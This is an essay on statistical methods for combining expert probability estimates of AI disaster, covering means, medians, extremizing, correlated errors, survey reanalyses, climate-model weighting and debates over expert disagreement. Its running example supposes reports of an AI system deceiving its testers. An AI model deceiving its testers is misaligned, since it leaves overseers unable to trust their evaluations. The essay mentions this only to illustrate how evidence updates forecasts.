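Suppose n people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for a yes-or-no event. The arithmetic mean, which statisticians also call the linear pool, is

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle answer, or halfway between the two middle ones if n is even.

For the geometric mean of odds, one first turns each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), then multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

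O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = O / (1 + O)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, so for a yes-or-no event the method is also called the logarithmic pool. Both the geometric and arithmetic means have weighted versions, which can, for example, give more weight to people with better forecasting records.

In a hypothetical panel of eleven people, six skeptics put the risk of an AI disaster at 0.1% and five worried members put it at 20%. The second column shows the results if one skeptic switches to 20%.

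| Formula | Six at 0.1%, five at 20% | Five at 0.1%, six at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median | 0.1% | 20% |

For the first panel, the highest result is 91 times the lowest. When one person moves from the lower camp to the higher one, the arithmetic mean rises by a fifth and the geometric mean of odds by about two-thirds, but the median becomes 200 times as high. Nobody on the panel gives an estimate between 0.1% and 20%, so the median jumps from one camp's estimate to the other's when the majority changes.

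The choice of formula matters much less when people roughly agree. If all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the two kinds of mean usually differ by no more than about three percentage points. The formulas differ most when estimates are far below 10% and far apart, as estimates of AI risk often are.

### When each formula makes sense

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the theories is correct and nobody can tell which. An outsider might accept that the risk is 0.1% if the skeptics' theory is true and 20% if the other is. If the outsider also takes each theory's share of the panel as its probability, the law of total probability gives a risk of 6/11 × 0.1% + 5/11 × 20%, or 9.1%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging on these grounds.

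Averaging the panel's estimates weights each theory by the number of experts who hold it, which is a poor measure of how likely the theory is. If five more skeptics joined the panel, all of them students of the first six, the mean would fall to 6.3% even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to how extreme the low answers are. If the six skeptics had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be 9.1%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.2% to 0.03%. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled figure 0%, even if everyone else says 50%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the skeptics can really distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million, but a drawback if they picked a tiny number to express disbelief. The second possibility is a worry because, in the survey of college graduates, a new answer format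 and a few examples lowered the median 750,000-fold.

The median works well when most people in a group are roughly right and a few have misread the question or mistyped, because one wild answer barely affects it. But when a panel is divided, the median reflects only the larger camp's view.

The right way to combine estimates also depends on what the result will be used for. Suppose two experts put the chance that an institution collapses in any given year at 10% and 0.1%. If those chances stay constant, the first expert expects it to last 10 years and the second expects 1,000. Someone who finds them equally credible should expect 505 years. Averaging the yearly chances first gives 5.05%, which implies only about 20 years. When experts reason from different theories, it is therefore safer to calculate the outcome under each theory and then average the outcomes.

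### Updating before or after pooling

Ideally, combining people's estimates and then updating on new evidence should give the same result as having each person update first. Statisticians call this external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that without this property, someone who controls a piece of information could influence the result by choosing when to release it.

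Suppose all eleven people on the original panel read a report and agree that it was ten times as likely to appear if a disaster is coming as if one isn't. Everyone's odds of disaster go up tenfold, so the skeptics move to about 1% and the worried members to about 71%.

| Formula | Update first, then pool | Pool first, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 33% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11% | 11% |
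| Median | 1% | 1% |

The geometric mean of odds passes the test because multiplying everyone's odds by ten multiplies their geometric mean by ten. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula that always passes. The median passes here because there are only two outcomes and the report doesn't change the order of the answers. With more outcomes, medians may not even add up to 100%, as in the ESPAI question where the five medians added up to 75%.

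The arithmetic mean fails because it gives each person the same fixed weight. Suppose the report had a 50% chance of appearing if disaster was coming and a 5% chance otherwise. Before it appeared, the skeptics would have given it about a 5% chance of appearing and the worried members 14%. An outsider who treats the two camps as rival theories should therefore raise the worried camp's weight from 45% to 70%. With the new weights, the average of the updated estimates is 50%, the same as the result of pooling before updating. So averaging is consistent for someone who keeps revising the weights, but surveys normally weight every respondent equally in every round.

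All of this assumes that everyone agrees about what the report means. Dietrich and List state this assumption explicitly. In their model, people can start from different probabilities, but they can't disagree about how strongly new information supports each possibility. Ruth and Karl, the two researchers who read the same report of an AI system deceiving its testers, disagree about that. Ruth's theory gives the report a likelihood ratio of 4, and Karl's gives it a ratio of 1. Pooling their odds with the geometric mean gives a probability of 5% before the report and 9.5% after it, as if they shared a theory that gave a ratio of 2, though neither of them holds such a theory.

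This also limits one of Dietrich and List's recommendations. They favor the logarithmic pool when people have the same information and interpret it differently, which seems to describe Ruth and Karl. But the argument for using it is that the pooled estimate will respond correctly to further evidence, and that holds only if people agree on how to interpret that evidence.

### Splitting and merging outcomes

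A pooled probability should also stay the same when someone lists the possible outcomes in more or less detail. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a case in which the geometric mean of odds fails this test. Exactly one of three outcomes will happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the three add up to about 97%.

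If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the other two, the geometric mean of their estimates is about 31.5% for every outcome. Rescaling these means to add up to 100% gives each outcome a third. But if the survey groups the second and third outcomes as "anything else", the same method gives the first outcome 32.5%. The arithmetic mean gives it one-third either way.

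The same thing can happen to Ruth and Karl before they read the report. Both put the risk of disaster at 5%. Suppose someone pools their probabilities for all four combinations of disaster or no disaster and report or no report. After rescaling, the logarithmic pool puts the risk of disaster at 4.1%, because Ruth and Karl disagree about how likely a report is with and without a disaster. The arithmetic mean stays at 5%.

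Dietrich and List explain that when there are more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only formula that meets two conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the probabilities people gave for that event, and if everyone has exactly the same view, the pool must keep it. This lets a survey team combine the answers one question at a time, and nobody can change the figure for extinction by adding or removing other outcomes.

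Each person's weight must be the same for every event. Suppose an expert on AI gives 20% to a disaster caused by AI, 0% to one caused by war and 80% to neither, while an expert on war gives 0%, 20% and 80%. Using each expert's estimate for their own subject gives 20% for AI, 20% for war and the 80% they agree on for neither, a total of 120%.

Not everyone thinks consistency under merging is desirable. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes someone who consults two professors and, suspecting that many professors are eccentric, also asks them whether Richard Nixon was an extraterrestrial. A professor who takes the idea seriously is probably a poor guide to the main question too. Pooling one question at a time with fixed weights discards this information. An AI survey pooled this way could also ignore useful evidence, such as a respondent's other answers showing that they misunderstood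 the definition of HLMI.

The only formulas that pass both the updating test and the merging test are those that adopt one person's view and ignore everyone else's. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarizes this result and an objection to the tests themselves, made by the statistician Dennis Lindley and by Genest and Zidek in their classic survey, *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). They argued that a pooled distribution isn't any single person's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one. This is persuasive if the pool is only a summary of opinion, but less so if a government plans to use the figure as its own estimate and revise it as evidence comes in.

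Pooling can also make two events correlated in the combined estimate when every expert considers them independent. Suppose an optimist gives each of two safeguards a 10% chance of failing, a pessimist gives each 90%, and both think the failures are independent. Averaging their views makes each failure 50% likely and both together 41% likely (the average of 1% and 81%), whereas multiplying the two 50% averages gives only 25%. A team that pools the answers to each step of an argument like Carlsmith's before multiplying them can therefore understate the risk.

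### Extremizing

All three formulas give a result between the lowest and highest answers, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. Suppose two experts both start by giving an event a 50% probability, and each then finds independent evidence that counts against it by 3 to 1. Each expert goes down to 25%, so any average of their answers is 25%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 9 to 1 against, or 10%.

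Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled odds O further away from the starting odds b:

extremized odds = b × (O / b)^d, where d is greater than 1

If n people have completely separate information, d should be n. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. In the example, b is 1, O is 1/3 and d is 2, which gives odds of 1/9, or a probability of 10%. If people share some of their information, d should be smaller, and if they share all of it, no correction is needed.

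The experts' starting point can reverse the direction of the correction. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%. They report 25% in both cases, so their answers alone don't show whether the pooled figure should be above or below it.

Extremizing has done well on ordinary forecasting questions. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden showed that, if each additional forecaster contributes less new information than the one before, a d of about 1.73 is a good choice for large groups by one worst-case measure. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, a formula based on their method outscored the mean, the median and the site's own predictions. The formula's starting point was 36%, the share of those questions that resolved "yes", which forecasters couldn't have known in advance.

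There is no such record for AI disasters. With a d of 1.73, the divided panel's 1.2% would become 0.05% if the starting point were 50%, and 0.4% if it were 5%. Treating all eleven people as having completely separate information, with a starting point of 5%, would give about one in 166 million. That is far below even the skeptics' estimate because the formula counts each of the six low answers as separate evidence.

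Separate theories don't justify extremizing. If Ruth and a colleague who shares her theory are both at 17% after reading different reports, their combined estimate should be 46%, but if they have read the same report, it should stay at 17%. Ruth and Karl have also read the same report, so neither has evidence that the other lacks, and extremizing would count the report more than once. People in the adversarial collaboration spent two months sharing what they knew, so their remaining disagreement was probably more about theory than information, and extremizing their estimates would make little sense.

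### Why more respondents can't fix a shared error

A large sample reduces errors that people make independently, because some guess too high and others too low. It doesn't reduce an error that they all share. If every respondent's error has the same variance σ², and the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average's error = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

equivalent number of independent respondents = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

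*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller group of independent ones. The table applies the formula to three group sizes, the largest being the full 2023 ESPAI sample.

| Correlation between errors | 11 people | 100 people | 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|---|
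| 0 | 11 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, 2,778 respondents provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. The 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question would also be equivalent to about 3.3. However many people take part, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, makes 2,778 respondents equivalent to about 97 independent ones.

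Nobody knows the real correlation for estimates of AI risk. For questions with known answers, researchers can check how often experts made mistakes in the same direction, but the question about extinction has no known answer. Still, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) gives reasons to expect some correlation. In its model, agreement between judges depends heavily on how closely the pieces of evidence they use are related to one another, and also on how much weight they give each piece. AI researchers read many of the same papers, and those with the same background theory are likely to weigh them in similar ways.

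Many forecasters underestimated the AI companies' 2025 revenue because they assumed it would only double or triple. Surveying another thousand people with the same assumption would have made the median more stable but no more accurate.

Using a single correlation for every pair of experts is too simple when the group is divided. On the panel of eleven, suppose the members of each camp make exactly the same error, and the two camps' errors are unrelated but equally large on average. The eleven people are then equivalent to 1.98 independent ones. A twelfth person joining the smaller camp would raise this only to 2, but one with a third, unrelated theory would raise it to 2.3. Survey teams could therefore gain more from recruiting people who think differently than from inviting thousands more authors from the same conferences.

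### How Adamczewski's choices changed the ESPAI forecast

AI Impacts has to make more choices when combining dates than when combining probabilities, because each respondent gives only three points on a curve. To combine answers about different years, the team first fits a complete curve to each respondent's answers. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to test how much each choice matters.

The earlier analyses used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, so its curve can pass through any two points but usually not three. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The method for choosing the best curve made this worse because it counted the difference as a small error of ten points, even though the odds had increased 777-fold. Adamczewski switched to flexible curves that pass through all three points. This fixed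 some very bad individual fits but barely changed the combined forecast.

The next choice is how to combine the curves. Averaging people's years doesn't work because a few huge answers dominate the result. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The geometric mean of odds doesn't work either, because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, or had curves that came extremely close to those limits.

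Adamczewski could calculate the geometric mean of odds only after capping the extreme answers. The published method, averaging probabilities, gave roughly the same results as a geometric mean of odds that counts every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. That cap is severe for a survey that asks half of its respondents for the years in which their probability would reach exactly 10% and 90%.

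Adamczewski chose the median instead, mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. The other big change was to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, since Adamczewski considered both questions to be asking about essentially the same thing. The table shows when the resulting curves reach three probabilities.

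| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published date for a 50% chance of FAOL is 2116. The 2110 comes from Adamczewski's own table.)

Most of the change in the 50% date comes from combining the questions. Adamczewski notes that his method gives 50% dates very similar to those from the published method when the questions are kept separate. Combining them gives a date 26 years later than the usually quoted HLMI figure.

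The 80% date shows the effect of the median. If he had averaged the two sets of answers, the combined curve would have reached 80% somewhere between 2110 and 2843. The median curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than for either question alone. It is steeper because minorities have little effect on the median. In an average, a minority with high probabilities pulls the curve up in the early years, and a minority with low probabilities holds it down in later years.

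The respondents disagreed as much as before, although a steep curve can look like a confident forecast. For 2048, the combined median is 20%, but a quarter of the answers were below 1% and a quarter were above 60%. Adamczewski therefore shades the middle half of the answers on his chart. Earlier charts had a narrow band that showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

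| Change | Effect | Adamczewski's confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that fit all three answers | Minimal | High |
| Median instead of mean | High | Very low |
| HLMI and FAOL combined | High | Moderate |
| Range of answers shown | High | Very high |

He is most confident about showing the range, which doesn't change the combined forecast. He has very low confidence in one of the two choices that affect the dates most, and moderate confidence in the other.

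One argument for combining HLMI and FAOL is based on how people use the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, HLMI. A combined date would prevent readers from picking whichever they prefer. But if respondents understood the questions differently, the combined date of 2073 is a forecast for something that none of them was thinking about. Adamczewski replies that the published dates already combine two answer formats with very different results, so anyone who objects to combining questions should object to those dates as well.

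### The spread of answers in the XPT

The panel of eleven has two camps and nothing in between, but the XPT's answers are distributed differently. The 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 gave a median answer of 0.38%, and the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. More than a tenth of the superforecasters gave less than 0.00002%, the philosopher David Thorstad's figure for Carlsmith's argument, and some answered exactly 0%.

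Those zeros make the geometric mean of odds 0% for the whole group unless someone replaces them, and the result then depends on the replacement. If there were five zeros, replacing them with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million would reduce the pooled odds to less than a third of their value. The arithmetic mean would hardly change, because both replacements are practically zero.

The 29 AI experts' answers were less spread out. Apart from two much lower answers, they were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Answers spread perfectly evenly over that range would have a median of about 3%, which matches the experts' median. Their geometric mean of odds would be almost 4%, but their arithmetic mean would be about 14%, because the few answers near certainty contribute most of the total. The ESPAI's extinction answers show a similar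 gap.

The median is also much more stable for a group like this than for the divided panel. If 29 people were spread evenly over the range and one moved from the lower half to the upper half, the median would rise by only about 30%, compared with a 200-fold rise on the panel. The median can jump only if there is a gap near the middle of the answers, so a survey team should check for such a gap before relying on the median.

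Even the size of the disagreement between the XPT's two groups depends on the scale.

| AI causes extinction by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

The groups disagree most about 2030 when disagreement is measured by ratios, and most about 2100 when it is measured in percentage points. For small probabilities, the geometric mean of odds averages estimates by their ratios and the arithmetic mean averages them by percentage points, so the choice between them matters most where the ratios are large. If each group's median is treated as one estimate, the arithmetic mean for 2030 is 0.01%, about seven times the geometric mean of odds. For 2100 it is 1.7%, about 1.6 times the geometric mean of odds.

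## Arguments over whether an average across theories means anything

A pooling formula turns any list of probabilities into a single number, even when the experts who gave them hold contradictory theories. People disagree about whether to use that number. Some would average across the theories, while others would report the estimates for each theory separately. An expert might instead rely on one theory and largely ignore the rest, and some critics would discard the numbers altogether.

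### One probability for one decision

One argument for averaging is that people have to act even when experts disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor who must choose between surgery and medication for a patient when her colleagues are split. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to choose, because putting off surgery means continuing the medication. A government considering limits on AI is in the same position. If it would act on a 10% risk of disaster but not on a 0.1% risk, it needs some overall estimate of how likely disaster is.

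People who favor averaging see doubt about theories as ordinary uncertainty, like not knowing which of two bags a ball will come from. If 20% of the balls in one bag are red and 0.1% in the other, and a coin toss decides the bag, a bettor should put the chance of red at about 10%, even though neither bag has that share of red balls.

The standard method for doing this with theories is Bayesian model averaging. Each theory starts with a weight, which is the probability that it is correct, and evidence then changes the weights:

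new weight = old weight × probability of the evidence under the theory, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 100%

overall estimate = sum of (weight of each theory × estimate under that theory)

The table applies this to Ruth and Karl, the two researchers who read reports of AI systems deceiving their testers. It shows the view of a reader who starts out thinking their two theories are equally likely.

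| Reports so far | Weight on Ruth's theory | Ruth's estimate | Karl's estimate | Reader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 5% | 28% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% | 5% | 58% |
| 4 | 89% | 93% | 5% | 83% |

The reader's average starts halfway between Ruth's and Karl's estimates, then moves toward Ruth's because a run of reports is more likely under her theory than under Karl's.

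Surveys of AI researchers have no such mechanism. They weight each theory by the number of respondents who hold it, which depends heavily on whom the survey team invited. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, point out that any formula that ignores experts' past performance rests on the assumption that some experts do better than others only by chance.

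Counting experts also counts their shared evidence more than once. Forty researchers who rely on the same four papers may catch a mistake that one would miss, but their agreement doesn't provide forty times as much evidence as one reader's opinion.

A problem with model averaging is that someone has to choose the starting weights. When hardly any evidence distinguishes the theories, as with AI disasters, the final weights will be close to the starting ones, so that choice largely determines the average. For example, if one theory puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%, the average is about 2% when the first theory has a weight of 10%, and about 18% when it has a weight of 90%. The method also assumes that one of the theories on the list is correct. If they are all wrong, more evidence will just shift the weight to whichever fits it best.

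Defenders of averaging can reply that people who refuse to state weights for the theories still use them implicitly. A government that does nothing acts as if the alarming theory were unlikely or no policy would help. A government can also reserve some weight for a theory nobody has thought of yet, although someone would still have to guess the risk under that theory.

### Reporting each theory separately

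In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), Keith argued for reporting experts' judgments separately when the experts hold different causal models. In 1995, Keith and Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had published climate scientists' individual estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Morgan later discussed whether to combine such estimates in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) and in a talk that drew on it, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*.

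In the talk, Morgan says that showing the range of expert judgments is generally better than combining them. If the experts use very different models of the science, the combined result may not represent anyone's view. The ESPAI's date for full automation of labor has this problem because it largely averages two opposed camps.

Morgan's interviews differ from a survey in ways that make a headcount pointless. To understand the range of responsible opinion, Morgan chooses experts who cover every major interpretation in the field, however many people hold each one. Morgan also usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature. The colleague may remark that an expert's answer seems to conflict with another group's work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work and changes the answer. More often, the expert knows the work but distrusts how the group calibrates its instrument.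 Averaging the two figures would hide this dispute, which somebody might be able to settle by checking the instrument.

Separate reports leave the hardest step to the reader. A minister who receives the figures 20% and 0.1% may average them, or quote whichever supports a policy he or she already wanted. Journalists have done something similar with the ESPAI's two dates for human-level AI. Someone also has to decide which theories to include, and one extreme theory can greatly widen the range. Morgan has relied on personal judgment and reading of the literature to make this choice.

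The reply is that analysts can work out which policy each theory supports. If all the theories support the same policy, nobody needs to weight them. Otherwise, the minister at least knows which scientific question the choice depends on.

Morgan also describes a compromise, which John Evans and colleagues used in the 1990s to study the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. They asked health experts how likely each of several biological models was to be correct. An AI survey could do the same by asking Ruth how likely Karl's theory is, and Karl how likely Ruth's is. Each theory would then be weighted by the judgments of people who had considered both, instead of by its number of supporters.

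### A policy that works under only one theory

Morgan's firmest advice is never to feed experts' combined estimates into a non-linear model. In such a model, averaging the inputs first generally gives a different result from averaging the outputs. Multiplying two uncertain quantities is enough to cause the problem.

Suppose a government gives equal weight to two theories and is considering one policy.

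| | High-risk theory | Low-risk theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the policy | 20% | 0.1% | 10.05% |
| Share of the risk that the policy removes | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Reduction in risk, in percentage points | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The policy is equally likely to remove 10 points of risk or none, so the expected reduction is 5 points. But multiplying the average risk by the average effect gives only half that, about 2.5 points (10.05% × 25%).

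The averages leave out the fact that the policy works in exactly the case where the risk is high. Statisticians measure this kind of link between two quantities by their covariance:

average of (risk × effect) = average risk × average effect + covariance of risk and effect

Here the covariance accounts for the missing 2.5 points. If the policy halved the risk only under the low-risk theory, the average risk would still be about 10% and the average effect would still be 25%. Multiplying them would again give a reduction of 2.5 points, but the true expected reduction would be only 0.025 points. A reader who sees only the two averages can't tell which case applies.

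The mistake can reverse a decision. Suppose the policy is worth adopting only if it removes at least 3 points of risk. Someone who used the mistaken figure of 2.5 would reject it, even though the correct figure is 5.

None of this refutes people who favor averaging, because they get the right answer if they calculate the reduction under each theory and then average the results. But it is a reason not to publish an average risk on its own, since readers can't work backward from 10% to the risk under each theory.

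The example also weakens the complaint that the weights are arbitrary. The policy gives up 3 points, so it is worth adopting whenever the high-risk theory has a weight above 30%. Two officials who put that weight at 40% and 80% disagree considerably about the risk, but they should both vote for the policy.

### One vote per climate model

Climate scientists have also long argued about averages. Separate teams build computer models of the climate, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used to rely largely on simple averages of the models' projections. Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, questioned this practice of weighting every model equally.

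One problem was that the models were not independent. The collection behind the IPCC's fourth report had about 25 models, but some institutions had contributed two or three that shared code, data and expertise. Studies suggested that the set behaved like only five to ten independent models. The set was also not a random sample, because any team could contribute and teams usually sent their best model. Knutti suspected some "social anchoring", since it is easier to be in the middle of the crowd than far outside it.

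An average can also describe a climate that none of the models produces. If one model has a band of heavy rain in the north of a region and another has it in the south, their average has moderate rain everywhere. Knutti therefore doubted whether an average across models is always physically meaningful.

Still, Knutti didn't think it would be easy to justify giving some models more weight than others. Nobody can check a projection for 2100 in time to use it, so scientists have to judge a model by how well it reproduces the present and past climate. For many quantities, that fit has little relation to what the model projects. Modelers also adjust their models to match the observations used to judge them. Different models matched the past warming with different combinations of sensitivity to carbon dioxide and cooling from airborne particles, so a good fit could hide errors that cancel out.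 Giving less weight to outliers might only reward models for being alike. Knutti thought scientists would probably learn more from an extreme model, and from seeing whether it failed, than from another model in the middle of the range.

There was some evidence in favor of including everyone. When individual models are overconfident, adding even a poor one can improve the combined forecast.

The IPCC changed its approach in its sixth report, after several new models projected much more warming than other evidence supported. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) explains that the panel combined model results with observations to produce "assessed global warming". RealClimate (2021), a blog on climate science, declared that the report had finally ended model democracy, the practice of giving every model equal weight. *Climate simulations* (2022) urged other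 researchers to follow the IPCC's example.

The dispute then turned to what should replace weighting models equally. McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu, in *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, asked whether a model's record on past temperature is a good basis for weighting its projections of other things, such as rainfall, and answered that it depends. *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts screening out models that warm too fast as a stopgap, but objects that screening doesn't explain why those models warm too fast. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* recommends Bayesian model averaging, which gives the hot models less weight without rejecting them.

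Giving equal votes to theories of AI risk is even harder to defend than giving them to climate models. Climate scientists usually treat their models as complementary approximations of one system, whereas Ruth's and Karl's theories contradict each other. Climate scientists also have a long temperature record to test their models against. The weighting that replaced equal votes for climate models needs data on past outcomes, and nobody has such data for AI disasters. The answer "It depends" also applies to AI forecasters, whose success with benchmarks gives little reason to trust their estimates of danger.

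### When opponents aren't peers

The arguments so far concern an outsider choosing between other people's theories. An expert who already holds one of those theories may see no reason to compromise. Philosophers discuss whether to compromise in terms of epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about the matter in dispute. According to the equal weight view, anyone who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own.

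In the standard example of peer disagreement, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate each person's share of a meal. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. On the equal weight view, each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely, but neither should conclude that the share is $44. Similarly, people who average across two theories of AI aren't proposing a third theory.

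The philosopher Adam Elga defended the equal weight view in 2007 with an example about horse races. Two friends judge the winners of a long series of close races and never learn the official results. If one of them were 70% confident of being right every time they disagreed, that friend would eventually become almost certain of being the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because the only evidence for it would be the disagreements.

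But Elga also argued that the view requires much less compromise than it seems to. He imagined Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, how to treat the terminally ill and what place rights have in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Ann doesn't have to regard Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and honest Beth is.

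Ruth could treat Karl the same way. In her view, he is wrong about whether training gives AI systems goals, about what tests for deception reveal and about where disasters will come from. Elga's rule is a matter of degree, so she doesn't have to ignore Karl completely. Suppose that, before thinking about the report, she would have given him a 30% chance of being right if they disagreed. Her estimate should then be 0.7 × 17.4% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 14%. If Karl would have given Ruth the same 30% chance, his estimate should be about 9%. Their estimates would be closer than before, but both could reasonably stop there.

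Philosophers who favor compromise object that Ruth is using the disputed theory to judge Karl. According to a principle they call Independence, people may discount an opponent only for reasons that don't depend on the disagreement. Karl could use his own theory to make an equally long list of Ruth's mistakes, and the two lists would cancel out. On this view, Ruth should set aside the whole group of related questions before deciding how much to trust Karl.

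Elga answers that this would leave Ruth with nothing to judge Karl by. In his example, once Ann has set aside most of her moral and political outlook, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is, and the equal weight view gives her no guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a response. Two people rarely weigh exactly the same, but if nobody can tell which is heavier, it makes sense to treat them as if they did. Similarly, someone with no independent reason to trust either side should probably treat them as peers.

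Elga accepts that people should compromise considerably if they share most of an outlook and disagree about only a few linked questions. Many AI experts seem closer to that situation. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration both expected very capable AI by 2100 and could state each other's main arguments. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate so far. These are independent reasons for each side to respect the other's judgment, although accurate forecasts of hydrogen prices are weak evidence of good judgment about superintelligence.

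Elga's exemption doesn't help a policymaker who has no theory of AI. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and their track records. For AI risk, agreement depends on who takes the survey, people on each side have something to gain, and the track records don't settle the matter. A novice who can't judge the arguments has little basis for giving either side almost no weight.

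### Numbers too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should use neither the averages nor the separate estimates. They don't object to forecasting the risk as an academic exercise. But they think a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, especially if the burden falls mainly on some of them, and that no current estimate of extinction risk can provide one.

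They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- **From similar past events.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes. The proposed comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **From a reliable model.** Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable model of technological progress and politics.
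- **From the forecaster's judgment.** Without past cases or a model, the estimate is a guess, and the guesses vary enormously. In the XPT, a fairly worried AI expert's estimate was at least 100 times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster.

A good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it accurately, and the other never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better. The XPT had only 38 resolved questions. The example doesn't show that the real risk is small.

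In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace responds to the general criticism that AI experts have no valid basis for such predictions. Her main argument is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on the size of the benefits and harms. Without a trustworthy model, Grace argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

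In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that published estimates give people who debate AI policy a starting point. These people already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. With a published estimate, they can say whether they are more or less worried than a particular group, and why. Karger concedes that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" from strangers and would find an analyst's account of the mechanisms behind a decision easier to use.

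Narayanan and Kapoor say that probability estimates of AI risk mostly express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the probability of AI doom at 15% and considered that optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people stated their concern in words.

But words are no more precise. Morgan's talk describes an exercise in which members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to terms such as "likely". Their minimum probabilities for "likely" differed by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' ranges for "likely" overlapped with others' ranges for "not likely". If officials discuss AI disaster only in words, they may not notice that they disagree.

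Morgan supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about expertise. AI disaster clearly depends on how individuals and societies behave, and Morgan thinks that the more an outcome depends on such behavior, the more one should ask whether anyone has expertise in predicting it.

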